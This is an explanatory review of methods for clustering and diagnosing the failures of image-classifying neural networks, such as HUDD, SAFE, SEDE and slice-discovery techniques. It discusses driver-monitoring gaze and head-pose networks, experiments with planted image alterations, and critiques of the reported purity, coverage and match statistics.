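Diagnosing C1 requires judging whether a real driver could take the head positions in it, because the simulator settings don't record whether a position is realistic. If no driver could, the fault lies in the simulator for producing them. If a driver could take them briefly, for example while reaching for something, the failures matter, and C1 could be a training gap instead.

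In C2, the eyelid hides the information needed to predict gaze direction, but the simulator still assigns a direction to the closed eye. Training on more images labeled this way would not supply the missing information. A "closed" class would give the network a correct answer for these images.

C3 and C4 are the near-threshold failures discussed earlier, which could reflect either ambiguous images or too few training examples.

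C3 and C5 share the wrong output "top centre". Suppose that in one image the pupil is 30 pixels from the centre of the eye, at an angle of 66 degrees. "Top centre" begins at 67.5 degrees, so the network had a correct class to choose and narrowly missed it. Suppose that in another image the pupil is 3 pixels from the centre, at 150 degrees. The simulator labels that eye with a different outer direction, and the network again outputs "top centre". This driver is looking straight ahead, so neither the label nor the output describes the gaze.

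HUDD can separate these two images because equally high "top centre" scores can come from different neurons. The simulator settings can then support the distinction. Images in a cluster like C3 should have similar gaze angles, while those in a cluster like C5 should all have pupils near the centre but may have any gaze angle.

### How SAFE works without access to the failing network

HUDD needs a version of the network that can compute LRP. Companies often buy networks that they can't modify, and adapting LRP to a new design can be difficult. Attaoui and colleagues designed SAFE (2022) to need only the failing images.

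SAFE resizes each image to 224 by 224 pixels and passes it to VGG-16, a separate network already trained to classify photographs in ImageNet. SAFE uses the values in one of VGG-16's last layers as a numerical description of the image's shapes and textures. It then applies principal component analysis, which replaces many partly overlapping measurements with fewer that keep most of the variation. In the head-pose example, this reduces 512 features per image to 256.

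The clustering algorithm is DBSCAN, which finds dense regions using two settings, a radius ε and a minimum number of neighbours, MinPts. An image with at least MinPts others within ε is a core point. Core points within ε of each other belong to the same cluster, together with any other images within ε of them. DBSCAN treats the remaining images as noise and leaves them out of the clusters.

SAFE chooses both settings automatically. To find ε, it measures the distance from each image to its nearest neighbour, sorts these distances and looks for a sharp bend in the curve. It then tries several values of MinPts and keeps the one that gives the best separated clusters, as measured by the silhouette index. For the 1,580 head-pose failures, this gave an ε of 0.9, a MinPts of 9 and 20 clusters.

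DBSCAN can find long or curved clusters because each image only needs to be close to its neighbours, not to the middle of the group. Images at opposite ends of a cluster may therefore have little in common. DBSCAN can also miss rare failures. Attaoui and colleagues describe a group of ten images with the eye in an unusual position, which would count as noise if MinPts were above ten, though they consider such a high setting unlikely.

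SAFE also needs much less time and memory than HUDD. Attaoui, Pastore and Briand (2024) report that SAFE formed clusters in 2.5 to 3.5 minutes, compared with 16 to 65 minutes for HUDD. SAFE used at most 74 megabytes of memory, while HUDD used up to about 79 gigabytes, mainly for heatmaps.

SAFE clusters failures only by how the images look, with no information about what happened inside the failing network. It will therefore probably group two similar-looking images together even if the network failed on them for different reasons.

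Researchers can use these categories loosely, as Attaoui and colleagues do when they explain their head-pose clusters. They call a cluster of turned heads with one hidden eye "borderline" and attribute two clusters near class limits to an incomplete training set. Under the definitions used here, the labels could well be reversed.

*CAFD* (2026), which describes a method for finding faults in neural networks, still counts each cluster of failures as a distinct root cause. It estimates how many faults a network has by clustering the VGG-16 features of its failures.

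### Measuring what a cluster has in common

To check whether the images in a cluster really are alike, both studies measure how much less a simulator setting varies within the cluster than among all the failing images. For a setting p and a cluster C, the reduction in variance is

RR = 1 − (variance of p in C) / (variance of p among all failing images).

A value of 1 means every image in the cluster has the same setting. A value of 0 means the cluster varies as much as the failures in general, and a negative value means it varies more.

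For example, five failing images with gaze angles of 64, 66, 68, 70 and 72 degrees have a mean of 68 and a variance of 8. If all the failures are spread evenly around the circle, their variance is 360²/12 = 10,800. The reduction in variance is then 1 − 8/10,800, or 99.9%.

For the gaze and drowsiness networks, the researchers examined 13 settings, including pupil size, lighting and head angles. They counted a cluster as having something in common if at least one setting had a high reduction. With HUDD, every gaze and head-pose cluster reached a 50% reduction, as did 96% of clusters for the network that locates facial landmarks and 57% for the drowsiness network, which classifies eyes as open or closed.

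In the median of ten runs, all of SAFE's gaze and drowsiness clusters reached a reduction of 90%. With HUDD, 93% of the gaze clusters and 29% of the drowsiness clusters did. Attaoui and colleagues attribute part of the large difference for drowsiness to SAFE producing more clusters (26, compared with 14 for HUDD), since smaller clusters are more likely to contain similar images.

These figures show that the clusters aren't random, but the shared setting may not have caused the failures. Because the settings determine what a picture looks like, any method that groups similar pictures should find groups with similar settings, even among images that the network classified correctly.

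The 50% standard is also lenient for gaze angles. A cluster spread evenly over 255 degrees of the circle would just meet it, and one spread over 114 degrees would meet the 90% standard. Ordinary variance also treats 359 degrees and 1 degree as far apart, although they differ by only 2 degrees.

### Matching clusters to suspected causes

The researchers therefore added a test of plausibility. Before examining the clusters, they listed unsafe values: settings near or beyond which they expected the network to fail. For the gaze network, the list contained

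- the eight angles that separate the gaze classes;
- eyelid openings of 20 pixels, the limit between closed and open, and 64 pixels, which is abnormally wide;
- the head turned fully to either side, or tilted fully up or down;
- a pupil less than 11.5 pixels from the centre, which means that the eye is looking at the middle centre; and
- a pupil mostly hidden by the upper or lower eyelid.

A cluster matched a suspected cause if one of these settings had a variance reduction of at least 50% and its average in the cluster was close to an unsafe value. For most settings, the unsafe values divide the scale into ranges, and "close" meant within 25% of the length of the range. For the distances from the pupil to the centre and to the eyelids, the average had to be at or below the limit.

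The researchers also counted how many of the unsafe values at least one cluster had captured.

| Network | Clusters that match, HUDD | Clusters that match, SAFE (median and range) | Unsafe values covered, HUDD | Unsafe values covered, SAFE (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze | 87% (13 of 15) | 86% (83–100%) | 71% | 92% |
| Drowsiness | 57% (8 of 14) | 100% (93–100%) | 50% | 64% |
| Head pose | 88% (15 of 17) | 90% (84–96%) | 60% | 80% |

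The total of 15 gaze clusters differs from the 16 that Fahmy and colleagues report elsewhere in the same paper. The comparison between methods is also uneven, because Attaoui and colleagues trained each of these networks ten times for SAFE but had only one HUDD result for each, since HUDD was too slow to repeat.

The researchers had to leave out the landmark network because they could not say in advance which values would be unsafe. Where the network places a point on the lips may depend on the shape of the mouth, the position of the head and the shadows together. Almost all of its clusters had a setting in common, but nobody could tell from the settings why the network failed.

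Fahmy and colleagues also examined the clusters that did not match. One gaze cluster missed the 50% standard, with a 44% reduction in the distance from pupil to centre, but they judged from the images that its common feature was an abnormally wide eye. Another cluster showed pupils partly covered by the eyelid. The unmatched drowsiness clusters contained either narrow, almond-shaped eyes, which the simulator has no setting for, or partly covered pupils.

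They concluded that all the clusters had plausible causes. They counted clusters that matched a simulator setting in favour of the method and explained the others after inspecting them. These explanations may be right, but they weaken the test, because it is hard to see what result would have counted against the method.

### How many matches would occur by chance?

The gaze thresholds are 45 degrees apart, so "close" means within 11.25 degrees of a threshold on either side. These ranges cover 22.5 of every 45 degrees, so a cluster with a random average gaze angle would have a 50% chance of being close to one.

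The same is true of any setting with this rule, wherever the unsafe values lie, because the rule always accepts a quarter of the range at each end. For head pose, the researchers listed 0 degrees, which is the centre of the "straight" class, not a boundary between classes. Attaoui and colleagues (2023) left that value out when they reused the list to compare 99 clustering procedures.

Eleven degrees is also far from a threshold. In the earlier worked example, the network's angle error had a standard deviation of 3 degrees, so its estimate for an eye 10 degrees from a threshold would cross that threshold only about once in 2,300 times. Yet a cluster with an average distance of 11 degrees would still count as explained by the threshold.

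Together with the lenient standard for variance, the rule can accept a cluster with no meaningful common angle. For example, a cluster with gaze angles spread evenly from 0 to 240 degrees, two thirds of the circle, would pass both tests. Its variance is 4,800, a reduction of 56%, and its average is 120 degrees, which is within 11.25 degrees of the threshold at 112.5. Most of the actual clusters were probably much tighter, but the match percentages don't show this.

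A cluster can match by chance on more than one setting. Head pose has two, horizontal and vertical, and a cluster that is tight in both has a 75% chance of being close to an unsafe value in at least one. At that rate, 15 or more of 17 clusters would match about 16% of the time, so the 88% match rate for head pose is much less impressive than it looks. For gaze, 13 or more of 15 clusters would match only 0.4% of the time if each had a 50% chance, but these clusters also had additional chances to match, such as on the opening of the eyelids.

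#### An accidental control

The drowsiness results show chance matches directly. The drowsiness network only decides whether an eye is open or closed, so the thresholds between gaze classes don't affect its labels. But the researchers used the same list of 14 unsafe values for drowsiness as for gaze, and eight of them are gaze thresholds.

In Attaoui and colleagues' example run, the SAFE clusters for drowsiness "covered" four of the eight gaze thresholds, and the HUDD clusters covered two. These matches are very unlikely to explain the failures. If the gaze thresholds are excluded, SAFE covered all six remaining values and HUDD covered five, so the difference between the methods nearly disappears.

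The pattern was reversed for the gaze network, where HUDD covered all eight thresholds but only two of the six other values. It missed the head turned fully to one side, the head tilted fully up or down, and the pupil mostly hidden by an eyelid. SAFE covered all 14. Its advantage was in finding the non-borderline situations, which engineers are more likely to overlook.

The 14 values do not include the distance that identifies an eye looking at the middle centre. Finding C5, the clearest example of a missing gaze class, therefore does not raise the coverage figures.

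#### Counting images instead of clusters

The failing images themselves provide better evidence for the thresholds. Attaoui and colleagues (2023) used the same 25% rule to count how many of the gaze failures lay close to each threshold. The eight counts add up to 4,766, or 89% of the 5,371 failures.

The simulator samples gaze angles evenly, so about half of the 132,630 test images should be close to a threshold. The failure rate is therefore roughly 7.2% in the half of the circle near the thresholds and 0.9% in the other half, an eightfold difference. Unlike the match percentages, these rates take into account the images that the network got right.

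If failures with other causes are spread evenly around the circle, they account for about 605 of the failures near the thresholds. The remaining 4,161 would be about 77% of all gaze failures. This is strong evidence that closeness to a class limit contributes to most gaze failures, though it can't distinguish true borderline cases from failures caused by a shortage of training images near the limits.

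The cluster results are also less informative because 89% of the failing images are close to a threshold. An algorithm that only sorted the failures by gaze angle and cut the list into short pieces would also produce mostly matching clusters, probably at about the 86% and 87% rates in the table.

The results differed for the other two networks, where only 283 of the 506 drowsiness failures (56%) and 865 of the 1,580 head-pose failures (55%) were close to any suspected cause on the 2023 list. That list was shorter than the earlier one, which explains part of the difference. Still, a cluster average can be close to an unsafe value when many of the cluster's images are not, so a match for 90% or 100% of clusters does not mean that the researchers had explained that share of the failures.

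Neither SAFE nor HUDD found a head-pose cluster at −88 degrees, an extreme vertical position. In the later count, none of the 1,580 failing images was near −88 degrees, so for that network there were no such failures to cluster. This also casts doubt on the SAFE study's explanation, in which Attaoui and colleagues suggested that such images confuse the clustering because the eyes and the shape of the head are hard to see.

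#### Causes missing from the list

A more basic limitation is that the researchers did not derive the unsafe values from the training data. The gaze thresholds represent borderline cases. The values for closed eyes and for eyes looking at the middle centre represent missing classes, and those for hidden pupils represent unrealistic images. Extreme head angles may be rare in the training set, but the researchers chose them because they hide part of the face. To identify a training gap, they would have had to check how many similar images the training set contained.

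Examining settings one at a time also cannot identify every cause. Attaoui and colleagues (2023) give the example of a shadow that changes how the nose appears. The shadow depends on the combination of the light's direction and strength and the head's position, so none of these settings has to be unusual by itself. The researchers accept that the causes of failures already in a test set cannot be established with certainty, and they describe their list as assumptions about some of those causes.

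Attaoui and colleagues (2024) are less cautious in their conclusion, where they write that the clusters "appear to capture all possible misprediction causes". But the coverage figures can only support a claim about the causes the researchers had thought of.

### The white-teeth clusters

Clustering revealed one suspected cause that was not on the list. Two of HUDD's 17 head-pose clusters matched no unsafe value. Fahmy and colleagues inspected the images in these two clusters and found that they showed white teeth. No teeth were visible in the training images, and white teeth stand out in the grey pictures that the simulator produces to imitate a car's camera. They suggested that the teeth may have confused the network.

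Clustering found a pattern that a search through the simulator settings would have missed, because none of the settings the researchers examined involved teeth. The pattern is also the best candidate for a training gap in these results, since the researchers compared the failing images with the training set.

The test set leaves another explanation open. All the test images show a face that was absent from training, and the network got more than half of them wrong. Any feature peculiar to that face would be absent from the training set and common among the failures, whether or not it affected the output. The teeth may have caused the errors, or they may just be an easy feature to notice on a face that the network handled badly for other reasons.

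Fahmy and colleagues do not report how often the network failed on images of the new face with and without visible teeth. A much higher failure rate with teeth showing and the head at the same angle would considerably strengthen their explanation. If the rates were similar, visible teeth would be a feature that the failing images share with the images the network got right.

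## Experiments with failure causes planted in advance

No one knows for certain why the gaze and head-pose networks failed on their original test images, so researchers can't tell whether the clusters are correct. They can instead alter images in a known way so that the network fails on them, mix the altered images with other failing images, and check whether a clustering method sorts them by alteration. Attaoui and colleagues did this when they compared 99 analysis pipelines, each a sequence of steps that turns a set of failing images into clusters.

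### Six networks and nine causes

Four of the networks process computer-generated images of people in cars. Three are the gaze, drowsiness and head-pose networks, and the fourth classifies a rear seat as empty, occupied by an adult, or occupied by a child or infant without an adult. The other two process real road images, one to predict the steering angle and one to locate other cars. Their outputs are numbers, so the researchers set tolerances of 10.3 degrees for steering and 10 pixels for a car's position.

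| Network | Accuracy on its original test set | Planted causes | Altered images per cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze | 96% | 4 | 80 |
| Drowsiness | 88% | 4 | 20 |
| Head pose | 44% | 8 | 90 |
| Rear seat | 74% | 5 | 30 |
| Steering angle | 84% | 4 | 90 |
| Car position | 91% | 4 | 90 |

The researchers planted four causes in all six networks, and each of these changes the whole image:

- noise, such as a defective camera might produce;
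- blur, as from a shaking camera;
- darkness, set at the mildest level that made the networks fail; and
- scaling, which shrinks the picture and surrounds it with black, as if someone had misconfigured the camera.

Four more causes, used only with the head-pose network, cover part of the face: a hand, a white mask, sunglasses and ordinary glasses. The ninth cause is an everyday object on the rear seat, such as a washing machine or a handbag, that never appeared in the training images. Together, the nine causes make 29 combinations of network and cause, with 1,990 altered images.

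The researchers altered only images that the network had classified correctly, so undoing an alteration restores the correct output. This is much better evidence of a cause than a simulator setting that the failures share. It comes close to the ISO definition, under which removing a root cause reduces the failures.

The alteration may still be only part of the reason for a failure. Blur can push an eye at 66 degrees across the class boundary at 67.5 degrees more easily than an eye at 45 degrees. If a pipeline grouped the blurred 66-degree eye with other failures near the boundary, the scoring would count that as a mistake, although the grouping would make sense.

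Each set also contained as many of the network's original failures as it had images for one planted cause. The gaze set therefore had 320 altered images and 80 unaltered ones.

### Purity and coverage

Purity measures how far a cluster consists of images with one planted cause:

purity of a cluster = (images with its most common planted cause) / (all images in the cluster).

Coverage is the share of planted causes that the clusters reveal. A cause counts as revealed if it accounts for at least 90% of the images in at least one cluster.

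Suppose that researchers plant darkness, scaling, blur and noise, and a pipeline produces three clusters:

| Cluster | Contents | Purity | Cause covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 dark images, 2 unaltered | 90% | Darkness |
| B | 10 scaled images | 100% | Scaling |
| C | 6 blurred images, 4 noisy | 60% | None |

The average purity is 83.3%. Two of the four causes are covered, so coverage is 50%. The researchers ignored clusters with no altered images because they assumed these reflected the network's original problems.

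Both measures favour small clusters. A pipeline that put every image in its own cluster would score 100% on both but save the engineer no work, so the number of clusters matters too.

### Results for the 99 pipelines

Each pipeline describes the images numerically, may then reduce the number of dimensions, and finally forms clusters. Attaoui and colleagues tried eleven ways to describe the images:

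- four networks trained on ImageNet (VGG-16, ResNet-50, Inception-V3 and Xception), each with and without further training;
- two kinds of heatmap, one of the input pixels and one of the internal layer that HUDD selects; and
- an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and reconstruct them.

They combined each of the eleven descriptions with principal component analysis (PCA), UMAP or no reduction. UMAP reduces the data to fewer dimensions, in this case two, and tries to keep similar images close together. They then clustered the results with DBSCAN, a variant called HDBSCAN that allows a different radius for each cluster, or K-means, which assigns each image to the nearest of a fixed number of cluster centres. This gave 99 pipelines.

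The researchers recommend VGG-16 without further training, followed by UMAP and DBSCAN. This combination reached an average purity of 94.3% and a coverage of 96.7%, or 28 of the 29 planted causes. The closest equivalent of SAFE, which uses PCA instead of UMAP, had a purity of 87.7% but a coverage of only 54.6%.

| Image description, with UMAP and DBSCAN | Purity | Coverage | Clusters with planted causes |
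|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 94.3% | 96.7% | 174 |
| ResNet-50 | 94.9% | 93.3% | 179 |
| Inception-V3 | 90.7% | 100% | 161 |
| Xception | 88.8% | 90.0% | 97 |

The researchers preferred VGG-16 because it handled rare causes best, although it did not score highest on either measure. Choosing the best of 99 pipelines and reporting its score on the same images tends to exaggerate how well it will perform on other images. But all four ImageNet networks did well with UMAP and DBSCAN, so the result doesn't depend on one combination that scored well by chance.

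The rear-seat network was the exception, with purity below 80% for all four pipelines and coverage ranging from 40% with Xception to 100% with Inception-V3. Only the rear-seat network has the unseen-object cause, but Attaoui and colleagues do not report which causes the pipelines missed.

The recommended pipeline produced about six clusters for every cause it covered. For head pose, it produced 77 clusters for eight causes. The researchers think this repetition adds little work, and estimate that engineers save 91% of the work of viewing every image. The estimate assumes that viewing a whole cluster as a short animation takes no longer than viewing one image. An engineer who looked at five images from each of the 174 clusters would view up to 870 images, a saving of about 56%.

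Having several clusters for the same cause is a bigger problem when researchers use clusters to count faults, as in *CAFD*. With six clusters per cause, the count would be about six times too high. K-means produced far fewer clusters, between 18 and 24 in its best pipelines, but missed more of the causes.

### Why heatmaps and further training did worse

The best heatmap pipeline, which used HUDD's heatmaps with UMAP and DBSCAN, had a purity of 63.1% and a coverage of 76.7%. Attaoui and colleagues suggest that heatmaps are poor at capturing causes that affect every pixel. A heatmap mainly records which parts of an image drove the output. If the network fails on two faces because of blur, but one has a shadow on the mouth and the other on the eyes, their heatmaps may differ and the pipeline may separate them.

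If that is the main reason, heatmaps should do better on causes that affect only part of the image, such as sunglasses. The researchers give scores for each network but not for each cause, and the results are inconclusive. HUDD's heatmaps covered all four whole-image causes for both the gaze and car-position networks. For head pose, where half the causes are local, they covered six of eight. But the gaze and car-position clusters were quite mixed, with purities of 69.6% and 53.9%.

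Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026) use another method to find whole-image causes in medical images. In *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, they describe each X-ray by how much of its signal lies in coarse shading and how much in fine detail, which blur reduces and noise increases. They argue that a network's internal features can mask such differences, and they found that failures were strongly concentrated in certain clusters of X-rays with similar profiles.

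Fine-tuning, or further training on the images of a particular task, made the ImageNet networks much worse at finding planted causes. For VGG-16 with UMAP and DBSCAN, purity fell from 94.3% to 40.4% and coverage from 96.7% to 16.7%. Some fine-tuned pipelines did little better than chance. For head pose, for example, each planted cause made up 11% of the images, and fine-tuned VGG-16 with K-means and no dimensionality reduction had a purity of 15.8%.

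The researchers fine-tuned on each network's original test set, which contained none of the planted alterations. They argue that the ImageNet networks learned to describe the task's ordinary images and lost more general features that would have helped recognise unfamiliar objects or distorted pictures. The autoencoder has a similar weakness because it learns to keep only what it needs to reconstruct familiar images. Engineers looking for training gaps therefore have good reason to avoid features tuned to the data they already have.

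### Rare causes

In the main experiment, every planted cause for a given network had the same number of images. To study rare causes, Attaoui and colleagues made ten more sets for each network and randomly varied the number of images per cause. They called a cause infrequent if it accounted for less than 18% of the failing images in its set, the median share.

The recommended pipeline covered 100% of the frequent causes and 85% of the infrequent ones, while its average purity fell from 100% to 94%. Inception-V3 with UMAP and DBSCAN was nearly as good, covering 82% of the infrequent causes. The three K-means pipelines covered only 34% to 51%. K-means tends to form clusters of similar size, so it often spreads a small group of images over several larger clusters. DBSCAN can find a small group if it is dense enough.

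A cause that accounts for one failure in six is not especially rare, so the 85% average doesn't show how much weaker the results were for the rarest causes. The recommended pipeline was the only one with average coverage above 90% for causes that made up 5% to 20% of the failures. No pipeline did well on causes that made up less than 5%.

The experiment doesn't establish 5% as a general limit, because its sets were small. A cause below that share never had more than about 20 images, and one steering-angle set had two scaled images among 290. In the full set of 5,371 gaze failures, a cause with a 5% share would have nearly 270 images. DBSCAN requires a minimum number of neighbours rather than a minimum share, so it might find such a group easily. The experiment varied the number of images and their share together, so it can't show which mattered more.

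### Failures that nobody planted

Attaoui and colleagues also ran the pipelines on original failures of the gaze, drowsiness and head-pose networks. They used only failures whose simulator settings matched at least one suspected cause. This excluded 434 gaze failures, 223 drowsiness failures and 715 head-pose failures.

#### Gaze

Most of the gaze failures (4,766 of 5,371) lay close to a class threshold, but their number varied by threshold, from 386 near 67.5 degrees to 726 near 337.5 degrees. If the gaze angles are evenly spread, the range around each threshold should contain about 8,300 test images, so the failure rate varied from 4.7% to 8.8%, a difference that closeness to a threshold can't explain.

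Partly closed eyelids may explain some of the failures that were not close to a gaze threshold. In 795 of the failures, the eyelid opening was close to the limit between open and closed. The published totals imply that 624 of these (78%) were also close to a gaze threshold, compared with 91% of the other failures. A partly hidden pupil may make the gaze angle harder to estimate, which would lead the network to make mistakes farther from a threshold as well.

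The researchers list eyes looking at the middle centre, which have no class, among their unsafe values but give no count for them. Some of these images may be among the 434 failures that matched nothing. Others are probably in the threshold counts, because the simulator gives even a centred eye a gaze angle, and about half of all angles count as close to a threshold. The 4,766 failures may therefore include some caused by a missing class.

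#### Drowsiness and head pose

For drowsiness, 279 of the 283 failures that matched a suspected cause received the label "unrealistic", which here means that an eyelid hid most of the pupil. The eyelid opening was close to the limit between open and closed in 192 of the 283, and all but four of those were also "unrealistic". The data therefore can't separate borderline cases from simulator artefacts. A hidden pupil also isn't always unrealistic, since a driver's pupils are hidden whenever their eyes close. Judging whether hidden pupils caused the failures would also require counting them among the images that the network classified correctly.

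Only 36 of the 1,580 head-pose failures involved extreme positions (the sum of four counts), while hundreds lay close to the boundaries between classes.

#### How the pipelines scored

The recommended pipeline had an average purity of 87% and a coverage of 100% on these original failures. Full coverage was easier to reach because the researchers dropped the 90% requirement, so a cluster covered whichever suspected cause was most common in it. High purity was easy to reach for the drowsiness network, where even random clusters would have had a purity of about 99% because nearly all the images shared one label. If the recommended pipeline also scored 99% there, its average for the other two networks was about 81%.

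HUDD's heatmaps with UMAP and DBSCAN had the highest purity on the original failures, at 92%, with a coverage of 91%. Their poor results in the main experiment may therefore be partly due to the choice of planted causes. Fine-tuning again gave mixed clusters. Four fine-tuned pipelines covered 77% to 95% of the suspected causes, but their purity was only 52% to 55%.

### The diagnoses that planted causes can test

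Most of the nine planted causes simulate training gaps. The network had not been trained on masked faces or on seats with washing machines on them, but its classes included a correct answer for these images. Attaoui and colleagues compare the unseen objects to a label missing from training, but they also define a seat with only an object on it as "empty", so the network already had the right class and needed to learn that it applied.

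Some of the alterations could have other explanations. Strong blur or darkness may remove the information that distinguishes two classes, and then more training images would not help. Noise and scaling can come from a faulty or badly configured camera, and engineers may prefer to fix the camera directly.

None of the nine planted causes is a missing class, so the experiment provides the least evidence about that diagnosis. Researchers could plant one with the same method. They could take an eye that the gaze network classifies correctly, use the simulator to move the pupil to the middle centre, and check whether the pipeline groups such images together.

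A perfect purity score shows that the images in a cluster share a planted cause, but not whether that cause is a training gap, an ambiguity or a missing class. For example, a cluster of 20 dark images has a purity of 100% whether the network lacked dark training images or the images in the cluster were too dark for anyone to read.

### Benchmarks with other kinds of causes

Machine-learning researchers study a similar problem under the name of slice discovery. An error slice is a meaningful group of inputs on which a network does unusually badly, such as photographs of waterbirds on land. *Domino* (2022) introduced a framework for testing slice-discovery methods on large numbers of planted slices. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) uses the resulting benchmark, dcbench, which has 886 settings. Each consists of a trained network and images from known slices of three types:

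- rare slices, which have few training examples and so resemble training gaps;
- correlation slices, in which a misleading pattern from the training data no longer holds; and
- noisy-label slices, in which many of the recorded answers are wrong.

The 2025 method, MCSD, looks for clusters of failures with similar image features. It outperformed Domino and two other methods on all three types of slice, so clustering can help find label errors and misleading correlations as well as training gaps. But the benchmark tests only whether a method finds the right images, not whether it can identify the type of slice.

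*Domino* suggests future work on weak slices, which raise the failure rate only slightly. Attaoui and colleagues did not test weak slices because they chose alterations that made the network fail.

#### Reading the type of cause from a cluster

*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to identifying the type of cause. It uses a concept bottleneck model, a network that first predicts named concepts, such as "dark skin", and then chooses a class from those predictions alone. CB-SLICE finds the concepts that most affect the wrong outputs, clusters the failing images by the network's scores for those concepts, and lists the concepts that define each cluster.

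In one test, the network adds two handwritten digits. The researchers coloured 90% of the "1, 1" pairs red and made "2, 2" pairs rare, which planted two causes of failure, pairs of ones that aren't red and pairs of twos. They measured success with Precision@10, which is the share of the ten most typical images in the best-matching cluster for each planted cause that have that cause. CB-SLICE scored 0.95 or 1.00, depending on how they trained the network. Domino scored between 0.41 and 0.44.

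Part of the advantage probably comes from clustering only failures, as HUDD and SAFE do. The comparison with Domino also depends heavily on the test data. On Waterbirds, a set of images of birds against land or water backgrounds, Konforti and colleagues report scores of 0.53 to 0.72 for Domino, while another study, described below, reports 1.00. Konforti and colleagues took their validation images from the training data, where waterbirds on land and landbirds on water are rare, which may explain some of the difference.

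The concept predictions also hint at the type of cause. If the network gets the concepts wrong, it has misread the image, as in one cluster where it kept reading a 3 on the right as a 2. If the concepts are right but the class is wrong, the combination was usually rare in training. For example, in the pairs of ones that weren't red, the network recognised both digits but still gave the wrong sum.

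CB-SLICE is a promising way to identify training gaps, but the evidence for it consists of selected examples, with no measurement of how often the diagnosis is right. It also requires a suitable network and a complete list of concepts. If the list omits "looking at the middle centre", for example, CB-SLICE can't identify that as the reason for a failure.

The Waterbirds results show that finding a planted group can reveal only part of the cause of a failure. The network classified about 80% of land birds on water correctly. In one cluster of failures, it had also wrongly predicted that the birds were medium-sized, a feature that belongs to waterbirds about 94% of the time in that dataset. The background and the predicted size together explain those failures better than the background alone.

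#### Describing failures in words

Several recent methods use vision-language models, which process images and text, to describe what failing images share. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) subtracts the average features of each class before clustering, so that the clusters reflect the surroundings more than the main object. A model then describes each cluster in five words. *VISLIX* (2025) warns that earlier descriptions are often too general to capture subtle errors. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) searches features people defined beforehand, because developers who can't say what a weak group has in common don't know what new data to collect.

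Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GH-ESD*, tested such descriptions on failures that nobody had planted. They ran four object detectors on more than 12,000 images, including road scenes from the KITTI driving dataset. Three experienced researchers examined the errors and defined 21 groups for object detection, such as bicycles partly hidden by a person. Annotators then spent 1,500 hours matching errors to groups, for this task and a second one. Before the test, Zhang and colleagues corrected all wrong outputs that fit none of the groups. The remaining errors are more realistic than planted ones, but the task is easier than in practice, where engineers also face failures that fit no known group.

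Their method first asks a language model to propose conditions that might cause errors. A vision-language model then scores how well each object fits each condition, and the method keeps only conditions for which errors become more common as the fit improves. It achieved a Precision@10 of 0.73, compared with 0.63 for the best earlier method, HiBug2, which searches combinations of tags. It also produced 102 descriptions instead of 3,666 and, as judged by a language model, covered 90% of the experts' groups instead of 71%. The same study reports a score of 1.00 for Domino on Waterbirds.

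The last step uses objects that the detector got right as well as those it got wrong, so it can reject a plausible explanation. For example, the method rejected "very distant cars" as a cause of missed detections because errors did not rise consistently with how well the cars fitted that description. There were too few examples of cars severely hidden by trees to decide whether that explanation held.

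## Experiments that search for similar images the network gets right

A cluster contains only failures, so it can't show whether a shared feature caused them. Suppose every image in a cluster shows a blue-eyed driver with their head at 45 degrees. The head position may cause the failures while the eye colour is a coincidence. To find out, engineers can change one feature at a time. If the network still fails when the eyes are brown, but gives the right answer when the head turns back to 30 degrees, the head position matters and the eye colour probably doesn't. A passing image (one the network gets right) is most informative when it matches a failing image in everything except the suspected feature.

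*Assessing Systematic Weaknesses of DNNs using Counterfactuals* (Gannamaneni, Mock and Akila, 2023) shows how misleading a comparison without matching can be. The researchers studied a network that labels every pixel of a simulated street scene. The simulator's pedestrians come from a set of numbered 3D figures, and the network did worst on figures 9 and 23. The researchers scored each pedestrian from 0 to 1 by how well the area the network marked overlapped with the true one. They then paired pedestrians of each weak figure with pedestrians of four strong figures, choosing those most similar in distance, visibility, size and position.

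| Weak figure | Gap to the strong figures, all pedestrians | Gap, matched pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.16 to 0.18 | −0.03 to 0.05 |
| 23 | 0.18 to 0.20 | 0.22 to 0.24 |

Figure 9 did badly mainly because it appeared in difficult circumstances, so training on more images of it would probably not help much. Figure 23 remained just as hard after matching. It also had only about half as many training images as the best figure, which suggests a training gap.

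The study left out pedestrians that the network missed completely, so it doesn't explain the most dangerous failures. Matching works only for attributes that someone has recorded. For example, if figure 23 wears clothes that blend into the road, the comparison can't separate the effect of the clothes from the effect of the figure's other features.

### How SEDE finds matching images

Gannamaneni and colleagues looked for matches among existing images, but a simulator can also generate new ones. *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (2020) introduced DeepJanus, which searches for pairs of similar inputs, one that a system handles correctly and one that it doesn't. Engineers still have to work out how the inputs in each pair differ.

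SEDE (Simulator-based Explanations for DNN failurEs) writes a rule describing how the images a network gets wrong differ from similar ones it gets right. It also starts from real photographs, which have no record of head angle or lighting. Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2022), in *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events*, tested it on one network that locates facial landmarks and two that classify head pose. The landmark network and one head-pose network used IEE-Faces, a simulator with 13 parameters. The other head-pose network used IEE-Humans, which renders people in more detail and has 23 parameters.

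SEDE first groups the failing photographs with HUDD, which produced 31 clusters for the three networks. It then runs three searches for each cluster, all using genetic algorithms. Each search starts with a set of candidate images, repeatedly combines and alters their simulator settings, and keeps the images with the best scores. The searches ran for 100 rounds with 25 images at a time.

- The search for representative images looks for varied simulator images that belong to the cluster. An image belongs if its heatmap is at least as close to that of the cluster's most central photograph as the heatmap of the farthest photograph in the cluster.
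- The search for failing images looks for a close neighbour of each representative image that also belongs to the cluster and makes the network fail.
- The search for passing images looks for a close neighbour of each failing image that the network gets right. This neighbour may lie outside the cluster.

The scoring leads each search through its requirements in order. In the search for failing images, lower scores are better:

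| Situation | Score |
|---|---|
| The image is outside the cluster | 3 + its distance from the central photograph, in cluster radii |
| It is in the cluster but closest to a different representative image | 2 + its distance from the intended one |
| It is closest to the intended one, but the network gets it right | 1 + (1 − the network's uncertainty) |
| It meets all the requirements and the network fails | Its distance from the representative image |

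An image 1.4 radii from the centre therefore scores 4.4. An image that the network gets right with an uncertainty of 0.7 scores 1.3, and a failing image at a distance of 0.05 scores 0.05.

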